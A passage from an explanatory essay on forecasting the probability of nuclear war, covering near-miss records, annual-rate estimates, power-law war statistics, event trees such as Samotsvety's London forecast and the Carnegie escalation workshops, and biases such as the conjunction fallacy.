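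Baum and colleagues did not calculate a total probability because they thought it would take considerable guesswork and would probably be badly wrong. They would have had to judge how close each incident came to war, and specialists disagree about that. They contrast a 2014 study by Patricia Lewis and others, which argued that many incidents came quite close, with a 2017 paper by Bruno Tertrais, which argued that none had come close since 1945. The numbers of incidents in different scenarios are also not comparable, because Baum and colleagues searched more thoroughly for wars than for terrorist plots, and the United States has released more about its incidents than other countries have.

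A forecaster who uses such a list has to choose a probability that fits the kind of incident it includes. If each of the 59 incidents other than the Second World War had carried a one-in-three chance of nuclear war, we should have expected about twenty nuclear wars by now. The list has about 0.8 incidents a year, so an annual rate of 1% would imply that the average incident had about a one-in-80 chance of ending in nuclear war. The incidents are also not independent, since six of the 60 date from the Cuban crisis or the days just after it.

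### From incidents to an annual rate

Hellman's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012) explains an early estimate of the risk of nuclear war, which Hellman made in 2008 using only crises over Cuba. Hellman counted three events in 50 years that could have started such a crisis, or 6% a year. They were the placing of American missiles in Turkey, Ronald Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and American plans for missile defences in Eastern Europe. Only the first led to a crisis, which gives a crisis rate of 2% a year. Hellman then assumed a 10% to 50% chance that a crisis would lead to nuclear use, and the same range for the chance that nuclear use would lead to full-scale war. The result was 0.2% to 1% a year for nuclear use and 0.02% to 0.5% a year for full-scale war. Hellman considered these lower bounds, since a war could also start elsewhere.

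Baum and colleagues object that Hellman should also have used ranges for the first two steps. With only three events, slightly different luck could have produced none or six.

In the later chapter, Hellman estimates the risk of a major nuclear war from all causes at roughly 1% a year. A risk of 10% a year looks too high after 66 years of nuclear deterrence without a war. Hellman rejects 0.1% a year because it would mean the world could go about a thousand years, and so through about fifteen crises like the Cuban one, before war became likely. That argument depends on how dangerous such a crisis is. If each crisis has a 10% chance of ending in war, the chance that at least one of fifteen does is 79%, but it falls to 14% if each has a 1% chance.

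Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modelled a single route to nuclear war in more detail, in which American or Russian leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch their missiles. In the American system, a signal from one sensor prompts a conference of officers, and confirmation from another sensor prompts a second conference. If the threat still looks real, a third conference brings in the president, who decides whether to launch. From 1977 to 1983 there were between 43 and 255 first-stage conferences a year, and either none or two at the second stage. Barrett and his colleagues knew of no third-stage conference in the United States and of one equivalent in Russia, in 1995, when Russian radar picked up a Norwegian scientific rocket that resembled a submarine-launched missile.

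Nobody has launched missiles because of a false alarm, so the authors used a uniform prior, as in Laplace's rule, for the probability that a false alarm leads to a launch. They drew all their inputs at random 10,000 times. The middle 90% of the results put the probability of war between 0.02% and 7% a year, with a median of 0.9%. When they assumed that leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, the range was 0.001% to 5% and the median 0.3%. The top of the first range is hard to believe, since a steady 7% a year would imply a 93% chance of war in the 37 years the model covers. The authors advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values.

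Graves (2019), in *Time to Nuclear Armageddon*, used two incidents, the Cuban crisis and the Soviet false alarm that Stanislav Petrov dismissed in 1983. The second came 21 years after the first, and the analysis counts no others in the 36 years up to 2019, which gives a rate of one new incident in 57 years. Graves gave each future incident an average 45% chance of causing a nuclear war, and reported an 11% chance of such a war within 40 years. Wikiversity's *Time to extinction of civilization* (2019) explains that the estimate is for a war and nuclear winter that kill 98% of humanity, an outcome the analysis assumes would follow any war that started this way.

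These inputs should give a much higher figure than 11%. Taken at face value, they imply

1 − e^(−40 × 0.45/57) = 27%.

Graves also allowed for uncertainty about the 57 years, which properly lowers the result, for the same reason that compounding an uncertain rate exaggerates the risk over a century. With Graves's prior, the chance becomes

1 − 57/(57 + 0.45 × 40) = 24%.

The rest of the gap comes from a mistake in the simulation. In its published code, *Time to nuclear Armageddon* draws a possible average interval between crises and then treats that average as the actual wait for the next crisis. The chance that the average is below 40 years is e^(−57/40), and 45% of that is 11%. But a crisis can easily come within 40 years even if the average interval is much longer. Graves's assumptions therefore support a figure of about 24%.

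| Analysis | Event | Annual probability |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 method | Nuclear use in a crisis over Cuba | 0.2% to 1% |
| Hellman, later chapter | Major nuclear war from any cause | About 1%, within a range of 0.3% to 3% |
| Barrett and colleagues | US-Russian war caused by a false alarm | 0.02% to 7%, median 0.9% |
| Graves, corrected | War that kills 98% of humanity | About 0.7% |

Several of these figures are close to 1%, as is the 1.4% a year that Graves lists for Lundgren's *What Are the Odds?* (2013), which looked at three pathways to nuclear war over 66 years. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimates share inputs. Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman, and both Hellman and Graves relied on President Kennedy's opinion of the Cuban crisis. The estimates also cover such different events that their probabilities ought to differ.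 War by false alarm, for instance, should be less likely than war from all causes.

### Why a near miss cuts both ways

A near miss shows that a dangerous situation arose and that something stopped it from getting worse. Whether it should raise or lower a forecast depends on what the forecaster was unsure about.

Suppose a government reveals that it had a serious false alarm last year and that a general stopped it. Maya was already confident that one such alarm in 20 would end in a launch, but she did not know how often they happened. She gave equal weight to one a century and one a decade, which meant an average chance of 5.5% a year, so her estimate of the risk of a launch was 5.5% × 5%, or 0.28% a year. An alarm last year was ten times as likely at one a decade as at one a century. Her odds on the higher rate therefore rise from even to ten to one, and her estimate of the risk rises to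 0.46% a year.

Leo already knew that such alarms happen about once a decade, but he was unsure about the safeguards. He thought they were equally likely to be good, with a one-in-100 chance that an alarm would end in a launch, or bad, with a one-in-two chance. His estimate of the chance of a launch was therefore 10% × 25.5%, or about 2.6% a year. The general's decision was 99% likely if the safeguards were good and 50% likely if they were bad. Leo now puts the odds that they are good at about two to one, and his estimate falls to 1.7%. Maya and Leo have both reasoned correctly from the same incident, and their estimates have moved closer together.

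It follows that merely counting near misses adds little. Suppose there have been n incidents in 81 years and none led to nuclear use. The incident rate is n/81, and Laplace's rule gives the next incident a 1/(n + 2) chance of ending in nuclear use. Multiplying them gives

n/[81(n + 2)].

This comes to 1.0% a year for ten incidents and 1.2% for 59, and Laplace's rule gives the same 1.2% without any information about near misses. More incidents also provide more evidence that incidents end safely. Similarly, in the model by Barrett and colleagues, halving the rate of false alarms reduces the risk by less than half, because fewer past alarms also mean less evidence that officers recognize them as false. To improve on Laplace's estimate, a forecaster has to find out how close each incident came to catastrophe.

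### Secrecy and hindsight

That is difficult because governments keep many of the details secret. Bennett, writing about case studies of nuclear risk, warns that this secrecy will make any list of close calls biased and incomplete, and suggests that a better list could help set a lower bound on the risk. A better list would set a lower bound on the number of close calls, but Leo's example shows that discovering more of them can reduce an estimate of the risk if they reveal safeguards that worked.

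Newly released facts can also raise or lower estimates of how close a crisis came to nuclear use. In October 1962, American destroyers used small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface near Cuba. The public learned only in 2002 that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and that, by one account, its captain had ordered the crew to prepare it before another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, calmed him down. The submarine's communications officer later said that they were never close to launching it on purpose. Hellman suggests that the chance of a launch was around 25%, since one of the two officers involved wanted to fire. That estimate relies on a sample of only two people, and accounts differ on whether the captain wanted to fire.

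Knowing the outcome also distorts judgement. Someone who knows that a crisis ended peacefully may overestimate how predictable that ending was. Others retell the crisis as a lucky escape and overlook the precautions that would have worked without that luck. Before assigning a probability, a forecaster can reduce both errors by writing down what the people involved knew at the time and what else would have had to go wrong for a catastrophe to follow.

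### Four crises

Participants in the Cuban Missile Crisis estimated its risk. Kennedy put the odds of war at "somewhere between one out of three and even", according to his speechwriter Theodore Sorensen. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk at one in 100, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, recalled seeing no real risk of a nuclear exchange. These men attended the same meetings, yet Kennedy's estimate was up to 50 times Bundy's. Kennedy's figure was for "war", however, which might have meant a conventional one.

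Hellman discounts the two advisers because they did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. Kennedy did not know it either, so his higher figure wasn't based on better information. More reassuringly, Hellman's *Optional Reading* quotes a history based on Soviet records, which found that Moscow ordered its commander in Cuba not to use any nuclear weapons. The crisis is good evidence that leaders can come close to war without knowing important facts, but it does not justify using one in three as the risk of every later crisis.

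Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, reports that in autumn 2022 US agencies saw a 50% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. Quoting that figure without the condition turns it into a far more alarming forecast. If the estimate was right, the overall chance of nuclear use was at least half the chance that Crimea would come under threat. Someone who also accepted an overall chance of 15%, the top of the range that Antony Blinken gave, could not have put the chance of such a threat above 30%. Ukrainian troops did not reach Crimea that year, so the absence of nuclear use is weak evidence about whether the 50% estimate was right.

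Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compared the world's situation to Russian roulette, with the trigger pulled once every fifteen years before the invasion of Ukraine and once a year during the war. With one bullet in six chambers, the annual risk rises from about 1% to 17%. Even at the higher rate, four years of war would have a 48% chance of passing without nuclear use, so that outcome would be only weak evidence against that rate.

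The fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025 is more useful for estimating what happens once nuclear-armed states start shooting at each other. Bunn describes it as the first large-scale air combat, with missile and drone strikes, between two such states. Baum and colleagues list at least two earlier cases of direct fighting, between China and the Soviet Union in 1969 and between India and Pakistan in 1999. None of the three led to nuclear use. Under Laplace's rule, adding the third case lowers the estimated chance that the next one will turn nuclear only from 25% to 20%. In 2025, India and Pakistan also showed that they are willing to strike deeper into each other's territory than they had for fifty years. A forecaster might reasonably expect more such clashes while thinking each one a little less likely to lead to nuclear use.

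The war that began with American strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026 belongs to a different class, because Iran cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons. The class includes the Korean War and the Gulf War of 1991, and no nuclear-armed state has used nuclear weapons in such a war since 1945. Slovic and McDermott (2026) argued in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that this record was a poor guide this time because of President Trump's psychological characteristics. The war has not led to nuclear use, but it may still have raised the long-term risk. Bunn thinks the attacks have probably strengthened Iran's reasons to build a bomb, and guesses that Iran is now more likely to have one in ten years. If so, a forecaster who recorded the war as just another one without nuclear use would miss its main effect.

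### The size distribution of wars

Crises and false alarms provide little evidence about how many people a nuclear war would kill. To estimate that, some researchers use a much wider reference class, all wars between states, and study how the number of wars falls as the death toll rises. Past wars roughly follow a power law, in which the chance that a war kills at least x people is proportional to x^(−α). If α is one half, multiplying x by 100 divides that chance by ten.

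Suppose that a war killing at least ten million people happens once a century. Killing all eight billion people alive would take 800 times as many deaths. A war on that scale would happen about once every 2,800 years if α is one half, and once every 80,000 years if α is one. Too few very large wars have happened to determine the shape of the curve at that end, and it may not be a power law. Estimates from different curves fitted to much the same record put the annual chance of a war that kills everyone anywhere from about 0.01% to less than one in a trillion.

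They also disagree about whether nuclear war belongs on the curve. Aaron Clauset's 2018 study of wars between 1823 and 2003 supports including it. He found that the violent period of the two world wars and the long peace afterwards were both statistically consistent with an unchanged process. The data do not yet show that nuclear weapons transformed war in 1945, but they would not show it clearly even if it were true, because a few decades without a huge war could happen either way.

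Critics reply that technology changes how large a war can become. The world wars were so deadly partly because of industrial weapons and global alliances, and a nuclear exchange could kill more people in an hour than most wars have in years. Past wars also gave governments time to stop as losses mounted. But fear of such destruction may make leaders avoid large wars, so it's unclear whether the old curve gives too high or too low an estimate.

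The curve is most useful for death tolls that wars have already reached, such as ten million. Extinction would take more than a hundred times as many deaths as the Second World War, so any estimate of its probability depends almost entirely on the choice of curve.

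## Breaking the event into a chain of steps

Estimates based on past crises depend heavily on one number, the chance that a crisis ends in nuclear use. An event tree splits that estimate into several narrower ones. The forecaster lists the steps that could lead to the outcome and gives each a conditional probability, which is its probability given that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the chance of the whole sequence. If several branches end in the same outcome and no two can happen together, adding their chances gives the total probability of that outcome.

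*U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2025) combined the forecasts of twenty subject specialists and professional forecasters. One question was whether the United States would deploy nuclear weapons in the Indo-Pacific before 2030. The participants thought this would depend on events such as a Chinese attack on Taiwan.

| Events over Taiwan | Chance | Chance of US deployment in that case | Product |
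|---|---|---|---|
| China makes no large-scale attack | 89% | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| China attacks and gains control | 11% × 36% = 4% | 38% | 1.5% |
| China attacks and fails | 11% × 64% = 7% | 15% | 1.1% |
| Total | 100% | | 6% |

The next stage works the same way. The participants put the chance of a nuclear exchange between the two countries at 3.4% if the United States deploys the weapons and 1.1% if it does not. Weighting those figures by 6% and 94% gives 1.2%. Hu and colleagues report 1.3%, and the difference is due to rounding. The participants also gave 1.3% when asked directly.

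Breaking up a forecast in this way lets people use what they know, though it does not create new evidence. A specialist on Taiwan may have a well-founded opinion about the chance of an attack but not about the chance of nuclear war. Some of the steps also have a better historical record than the final event. When two people disagree about the overall probability, they can find out which step they disagree about.

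### A nuclear strike on London

In March 2022, about two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the forecasting group Samotsvety tried to work out whether people should leave major cities. The group had won the first two seasons of a geopolitical forecasting competition. It asked eight people to estimate the chance that a nuclear explosion would kill someone living in London within the next month (Samotsvety, 2022). The Carnegie Endowment later cited widely differing estimates from the same eight people.

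The group put the chance of nuclear warfare between Russia and NATO in that month at 0.067%. If it happened, they gave an 18% chance that a nuclear weapon would hit central London, a 25% chance that a well-informed resident would not have got out beforehand, and a 78% chance that someone still there would die. Multiplying these gives

0.00067 × 0.18 × 0.25 × 0.78 ≈ 0.000024,

or 24 in a million. For someone with fifty years left to live, that is an expected loss of about ten hours of life. Samotsvety did not recommend leaving, because of the disruption and lost work.

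These figures leave out the highest and lowest forecasts. The rest ranged from 7 to 61 in a million. Including all eight reduces the combined estimate to 3 in a million, because the lowest forecast was one in ten billion. Samotsvety gives the highest as about 112 in a million, which is about a million times the lowest, not four million times as the Carnegie Endowment reported.

The first step in an event tree also needs a probability, and here that step had no more of a track record than the last one. One of the forecasters, Nuño Sempere, published a model that starts from Laplace's rule. Counting from 1953, the rule gives a probability of 1/71 a year, or 0.12% a month. Because the rule tends to overestimate, Sempere halved this to 0.06% a month, which is close to the group's figure.

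In the online discussion of *Samotsvety Nuclear Risk Forecasts March 2022* (2022), a reader objected that this was roughly the risk in an average month, which March 2022 plainly was not, and guessed that the true risk was ten or even a hundred times higher. The reply was that an average already includes the bad months. If a forecaster had given a 10% chance to a war like the one in Ukraine, that war could raise the risk to at most ten times the average, because with any larger increase the wartime months alone would account for more than the total risk. The reader accepted that a hundredfold increase was too much but still thought tenfold was reasonable.

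### An expert's reply

Peter Scoblic, a specialist in nuclear strategy at the think tank New America, then broke the forecast into steps. He thought it made more sense to begin with conventional war between Russia and NATO than with nuclear war, which had never happened between them. Conventional fighting would almost certainly come first, and the two sides had at least a long history of confronting each other without going to war. Scoblic put the chance of a conventional war that killed at least 100 troops in the next year at 5%, and the chance that such a war would turn nuclear at 25%. Multiplying the two gives 1.25% a year, or about 0.10% a month.

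| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warfare between Russia and NATO within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% | 1.6 |
| A nuclear weapon hits London | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
| The resident has not escaped | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
| The resident dies | 78% | 78% | 1 |
| Death within a month | 0.0024% | 0.037% | 16 |

Scoblic's result was about 16 times Samotsvety's, although they nearly agreed on the chance that a nuclear war would start. Most of the difference came from what they expected to happen afterwards.

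The largest gap was over whether anyone could control escalation once Russia and NATO had used nuclear weapons. Strategists have argued about this since the start of the Cold War. Scoblic thought Samotsvety had taken a confident position on an open question by giving London an 82% chance of being spared. London contains political and military headquarters, which Russian doctrine treats as targets. Scoblic also quoted General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, who said of an annual nuclear exercise that "it ends the same way every time", with global nuclear war. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because planners may write an exercise so that the forces involved can practise everything.

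Scoblic reached 65% by starting from even odds and adjusting upwards. Samotsvety replied that ignorance does not justify starting at 50%. The war might be a one-off accident, stay in Ukraine, stay in Europe or spread as far as London, and someone with no idea which of these would happen should give each 25%. Scoblic answered that the list was arbitrary. A forecaster could divide containment into a single battlefield, a region of Ukraine, all of Ukraine and so on, and the chance of a wider war would shrink with every division. Scoblic was right, but starting at 50% is equally arbitrary, because it treats escalation and containment as the only two possibilities. Laplace's rule has the same problem, since its answer depends on whether the forecaster counts in years, months or days.

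The two estimates of the chance of escape differed partly because of a misunderstanding. Scoblic had pictured residents trying to leave after nuclear war had begun in Europe, when the roads would be full. Samotsvety had pictured readers who had decided in advance what would make them go and would leave earlier. Scoblic agreed that such people would have a better chance, though he doubted that many would stay away for months. If both had used the same figure for escape, Scoblic's overall estimate would have been less than six times Samotsvety's.

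Samotsvety also criticised how Scoblic had used an average of earlier forecasts to judge the risk before the invasion. Scoblic accepted the criticism, but the 1.25% in the table came from his judgements about conventional war, not from that average. The exchange therefore didn't resolve the main disagreement, which was over whether a nuclear war would spread to London.

By October, with the war going badly for Russia, Samotsvety (2022) put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year at 16%, and the chance of a nuclear strike on London in the next one to three months at about 0.02%. The forecasters still thought escalation would probably stop. If the 16% was spread evenly over the year, the two figures imply that use in Ukraine had less than a 2% chance of leading to a strike on London soon afterwards.

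### The Carnegie workshops

James Acton, a physicist by training who co-directs the Carnegie Endowment's nuclear policy programme, was sceptical of such forecasts. In 2022, he thought the probability of nuclear use was so uncertain that he could not estimate even its order of magnitude. He and two colleagues then tested how much experts disagree.

The Carnegie Endowment held three one-day workshops in 2024, on conflicts between the United States and North Korea, Russia and China. Each had 12 to 14 participants, including nuclear policy experts, country specialists, skilled forecasters and a few psychologists. In all, 36 people completed the exercise; one attended two workshops and another attended all three.

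Participants read four one-page scenarios about the pair of countries in question, each set in 2029 and starting with 25 deaths. In one, the United States announces that it will station nuclear warheads in South Korea. North Korea fires at aircraft taking part in an exercise, and an allied strike on the missile battery kills 12 North Korean soldiers. North Korean missiles then hit the air base where the warheads would be stored, killing eight South Koreans and five Americans. The Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear Escalation Workshop* (2025) reproduces the scenarios for other researchers to reuse.

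Participants then estimated how the crisis might climb through six thresholds, counting the starting point as zero.

| Threshold | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The initial crisis, with 25 dead |
| 1 | Another 100 deaths |
| 2 | The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert |
| 3 | The adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region |
| 4 | The United States uses a nuclear weapon |
| 5 | The adversary uses a nuclear weapon against a US state |

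Each participant had to give the probability of moving from each threshold to the next. They could also give probabilities for jumps, such as from a nuclear alert straight to an attack on a US state. The five single steps and ten possible jumps allow 16 routes from the initial crisis to threshold 5, which the study treats as all-out nuclear war. The participants discussed what might drive each step but did not share their probabilities, so that nobody would copy a confident neighbour.

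### How far apart the estimates were

In one of the China scenarios, participants' estimates of the chance of all-out nuclear war differed by a factor of 10²⁰. If the crisis happened once a second, the expected wait for such a war would be about 11 seconds by one participant's estimate and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's.

Part of this comes from multiplication. Someone who gives a 10% chance to each of five steps ends up with

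0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵,

or one in 100,000. Someone who gives each step 1% ends up with 10⁻¹⁰, or one in ten billion. A tenfold disagreement at every step becomes a 100,000-fold disagreement about the total. Even a twofold disagreement at every step becomes a factor of 32.

But multiplication doesn't explain all of the spread. To reach their estimates using only the five single steps, the participants with the highest and lowest estimates would have needed to average about 60% and less than 0.01% per step, respectively. The researchers suspect that people who write tiny figures such as 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻¹⁵ mean only that they can ignore the possibility. But the researchers think the difference between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹⁰ is probably real, because skilled geopolitical forecasters can usually tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance.

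One of the study's original aims was to learn whether crises with North Korea were more dangerous than crises with China or Russia, and whether internal upheavals were more dangerous than external clashes. The spread was too wide for any of these comparisons to come close to statistical significance. The authors also regret using a different pair of countries at each workshop, because the three sets of results could not be compared directly.

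Participants were surprisingly confident about which route would lead to all-out war. Most of them stressed in discussion that the course of a crisis was hard to predict, but their estimates implied an average probability of 0.70 to 0.75 that such a war, if it occurred, would come by the single route they considered most likely. If all 16 routes had been equally likely, that probability would have been about 0.06.

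Participants disagreed about the most likely route, with between five and eight different favourites in each scenario. In one North Korean scenario, one participant was 99.999% sure that an all-out war would come straight from the initial crisis, while another was certain that it would pass through every threshold in turn, so at least one of them was badly overconfident. The design may have encouraged some of this overconfidence, because participants who left out the optional jumps automatically put all their confidence in the step-by-step route. But among participants who added at least one jump, those who added more were not less confident in their favourite route.

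In about two-thirds of cases, participants were optimistic that a war could be controlled after the first use of a nuclear weapon. They thought the most likely outcome was that the war would stop after the adversary's first use, followed by a stop after American use, with an attack on a US state least likely. That is closer to Samotsvety's view than to Scoblic's. But participants also thought that the adversary's first use would most probably be a test or a demonstration, which the study counted as nuclear use, and that the United States would probably not respond to one with a nuclear weapon. Their optimism may therefore be weak evidence about a war that begins with a nuclear attack on troops or a city, which is closer to what Scoblic was considering.

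They also disagreed about whether the original quarrel would still matter by then. Across all four scenarios, about half kept the same general view of how controllable the war would be. One participant in the North Korea workshop expected the four crises to develop quite differently before nuclear use and identically afterward. Another expected three of the four to develop almost identically until nuclear use and then diverge.

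The study found no relationship between participants' area of expertise and their estimates. It had so few participants, and their estimates varied so widely, that it could easily have missed a moderate difference between experts and forecasters. It does show that the disagreement was not simply between professions.

### Where reducing the risk pays most

People can agree about what to do even when they disagree widely about the overall probability. The Carnegie study calculated a "return on risk reduction investment" for each step, defined as the percentage fall in the chance of all-out war if the probability of that step falls by 1%.

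If diplomats could halve the chance of the last step, the forecaster who gives every step 10% would lower the total from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶, and the one who gives every step 1% would lower it from 10⁻¹⁰ to 5 × 10⁻¹¹. Both would say that the measure halved the risk. The overall level cancels out because the return is measured relative to the old total.

If a crisis must climb every step of the ladder, cutting any step's probability by 1% cuts the probability of all-out war by 1%, so it wouldn't matter which step diplomats worked on. If a crisis can skip steps, the effect depends on how many of the possible wars pass through the step. If a participant thinks that 70% of all-out wars would include a particular step, cutting its probability by 1% reduces the total by 0.7%, assuming that the prevented crises end there and don't escalate by another route.

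At the three workshops, the steps with the highest average returns were from American nuclear use to an attack on a US state, from the adversary's regional use to American use, and from a nuclear alert to regional use. A crisis might skip the early thresholds, but most participants expected an all-out war to pass through the later ones.

The measure leaves out how hard each reduction would be. When the organisers told participants which step had the highest return by their own estimates and asked for a practical way to make it less likely, many struggled to think of one. They tended to recommend what they would probably have recommended anyway, such as hotlines and better deterrence. The authors see more promise in preventing early nuclear alerts. Participants' estimates implied a 40% to 45% chance that, if there was an alert, it would come before another 100 people had died, and governments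 have more experience of alerts than of anything higher on the ladder.

Agreement on returns doesn't settle how much to spend, either. Halving a risk of one in 100,000 prevents far more expected deaths than halving a risk of one in ten billion. A government comparing nuclear diplomacy with, say, pandemic preparation still needs an estimate of the overall probability.

### Steps that depend on one another

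The most common mistake with an event tree is to treat the steps as independent. Suppose a crisis has to pass through five steps to become an all-out war, and the leaders in charge are equally likely to be reckless or cautious. Each step has a 30% chance if they are reckless and a 2% chance if they are cautious. Averaging gives 16% per step, and multiplying five of those gives 0.01%. Calculating the chance of war separately for each type of leader and then averaging gives 0.12%, about twelve times as high.

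The correct answer is about twelve times as high:

½ × 0.3⁵ + ½ × 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.12%.

Nearly all the danger comes from the reckless leaders. Once the first step has happened, the chance that the leaders are reckless rises from 50% to 94%, so the second step has a 28% chance and every later one about 30%. A forecaster who estimates each step without assuming that the earlier ones have happened will miss that rise.

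The London forecast had the same problem. Scoblic noticed that a resident's chance of getting out and the chance of a strike on London both depended on how fast and how far the war would spread. A fast war would make an attack on London more likely and leave residents less time to get away, while in a slow war London might never become a target and residents would have weeks to leave. The forecast therefore has to estimate the chance of escape in wars where a weapon does hit London, which are likely to be faster than average.

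A similar error comes from assigning overly cautious probabilities to the steps. People often hesitate to write 95%, even for a step that would follow almost automatically, and write 70% because it feels safer. Ten steps at 70% multiply to about 3%, while ten at 95% multiply to about 60%. Anyone who wants to make an event look unlikely can also keep adding steps. When a forecaster splits one step into two, the new probabilities should multiply to the old one. A forecaster who hasn't checked this may have lowered the total without learning anything.

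Forecasters should estimate the probability of the whole event directly before they build the tree. If the tree's result is a hundred times lower, at least one of the estimates must be wrong, and it may well be the tree's. Forecasters can also merge steps that would nearly always happen together, and test the method on an event that did happen, using only what people knew at the time. If the method would have given the invasion of Ukraine a chance of one in 10,000, they should trust it less.

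### Missing branches

A tree's total includes only the routes its author thought of. Hu and colleagues built theirs around a single route, in which a crisis leads the United States to deploy nuclear weapons in the region and the deployment makes a nuclear exchange more likely. They acknowledge that this leaves out cyber operations, attacks on leaders, political instability and failures of early-warning systems. They also left out interactions between simultaneous crises.

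Because a war over Taiwan can affect the result only through American deployments, the model's chance of a nuclear exchange by 2030 is oddly low even after such a war: 2.0% if China attacks Taiwan and gains control of it, and 1.5% if it attacks and fails. No event in the model can raise the chance above 3.4%. By comparison, Scoblic gave a 25% chance that a conventional war between Russia and NATO would turn nuclear. If a large attack on Taiwan had even a 10% chance of leading to a nuclear exchange, that branch alone would contribute 11% × 10% = 1.1%, almost as much as the study's total of 1.3%.

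Deployments also probably would not cause the whole difference between 1.1% and 3.4%. The United States would be most likely to deploy nuclear weapons when the region was already dangerous, so some of the extra risk would come from whatever had prompted the deployment and would remain without it. Hu and colleagues sensibly describe their figures as a guide to the relative importance of different routes and warn against reading them as standalone estimates. But the missing links between war and nuclear use could distort the ranking of the routes as well as the total.

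The usual remedy is to add a branch for everything else and give it a probability above zero. This can have little effect on the estimate. Scoblic thought that conventional fighting would come first in 95% of nuclear wars between Russia and NATO, so including the other 5% would raise the estimate only from 1.25% to 1.3% a year. But for a risk with many obscure causes, such as human extinction, the branch for everything else may be the largest.

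### Detail makes a story easier to believe

Detail can also push estimates too high. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

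That can't be right, because every future with both events is also a future with the suspension. Tversky and Kahneman call this the conjunction fallacy. They suggest that people find it easier to judge the probability of an effect given its cause than the probability of both together. An invasion of Poland would probably have led to a diplomatic break, and that high conditional probability made the combination seem more likely. A well-drawn event tree guards against this by having forecasters judge the cause and the effect separately.

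A more charitable explanation is that different people answered the two questions, and those who saw only the suspension may not have thought of Poland, while the others were usefully reminded of how it could happen. If so, the first group underestimated the risk because it failed to imagine Poland as a cause, which is just as bad for forecasting. Listing the ways an event could happen tends to raise people's estimates of its probability, which psychologists call the unpacking effect.

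Unpacking is useful when it reminds people of routes they had forgotten, but it can be overdone. Tetlock and Lebow (2017), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, studied how professional observers of world politics thought about alternative courses of history. Experts attached to a general theory tended to reject the idea that events could easily have gone another way. Encouraging them to imagine specific alternatives made them less certain, but the more they explored, the more they risked giving too much probability to too many scenarios.

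Forecasters can catch this by writing down every outcome, including the peaceful ones, and checking that the probabilities add up to 100%. Someone who has described eight routes to nuclear war in detail should spend similar effort on how each crisis might end without nuclear war. Asking for counts also helps, such as how many out of 1,000 similar crises would include an invasion, and how many of those would end in a diplomatic break. Tversky and Kahneman found that people make the conjunction error much less often when they think in counts. Counts don't fully solve the problem, because judgements of frequency have large biases of their own, as Kahneman and Tversky (1996) pointed out in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*.

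The same forecast can give a vivid route too much probability and the many dull or obscure routes too little. Tversky and Kahneman warned that scenarios make an outcome that needs a sequence of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways. They still thought scenarios useful for showing that something is possible and for setting bounds on its probability. Scenarios can also help forecasters decide which early signs to watch for.

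### When the argument itself may be wrong

Even a careful tree may contain a mistake that its author cannot see. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

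Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, or 10⁻⁹. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the reader still thinks the catastrophe unlikely, with a chance of one in a thousand. The total is then

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

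One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of the chance that the report is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, despite having strong reasons to be careful. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. In this field, Graves's simulation of nuclear war gave 11% when its assumptions supported about 24%.

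Ord and colleagues point out that an argument can fail in its calculation, its model of the particular case, or its background theory. For an event tree, the calculation is the multiplication, the model is the choice of steps, and the theory might be that leaders weigh costs and benefits at each one. The argument is sound only if all three are good enough for the purpose. A forecaster can check the multiplication in a minute, but has no comparable way to check how leaders would behave after a nuclear explosion.

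Correcting for uncertainty about the argument matters most when the estimate is tiny. An estimate of one in a billion can barely fall but could rise a great deal, so the correction should raise it. For moderate probabilities, the uncertainty is often as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it, and the correction hardly changes an estimate of 10%.

This undermines the lowest estimates in the Carnegie study. A participant who gives each of five steps a 1% chance gets a total of 10⁻¹⁰. But suppose there is a 1% chance that the ladder misrepresents how such a crisis would develop, and a 0.1% chance of all-out war if it does. The total becomes about 10⁻⁵, the same as if the participant had given every step a 10% chance. To defend 10⁻¹⁰, the participant would have to be almost certain that the ladder is accurate, which is hard to justify when experts in the same room preferred at least five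 different routes.

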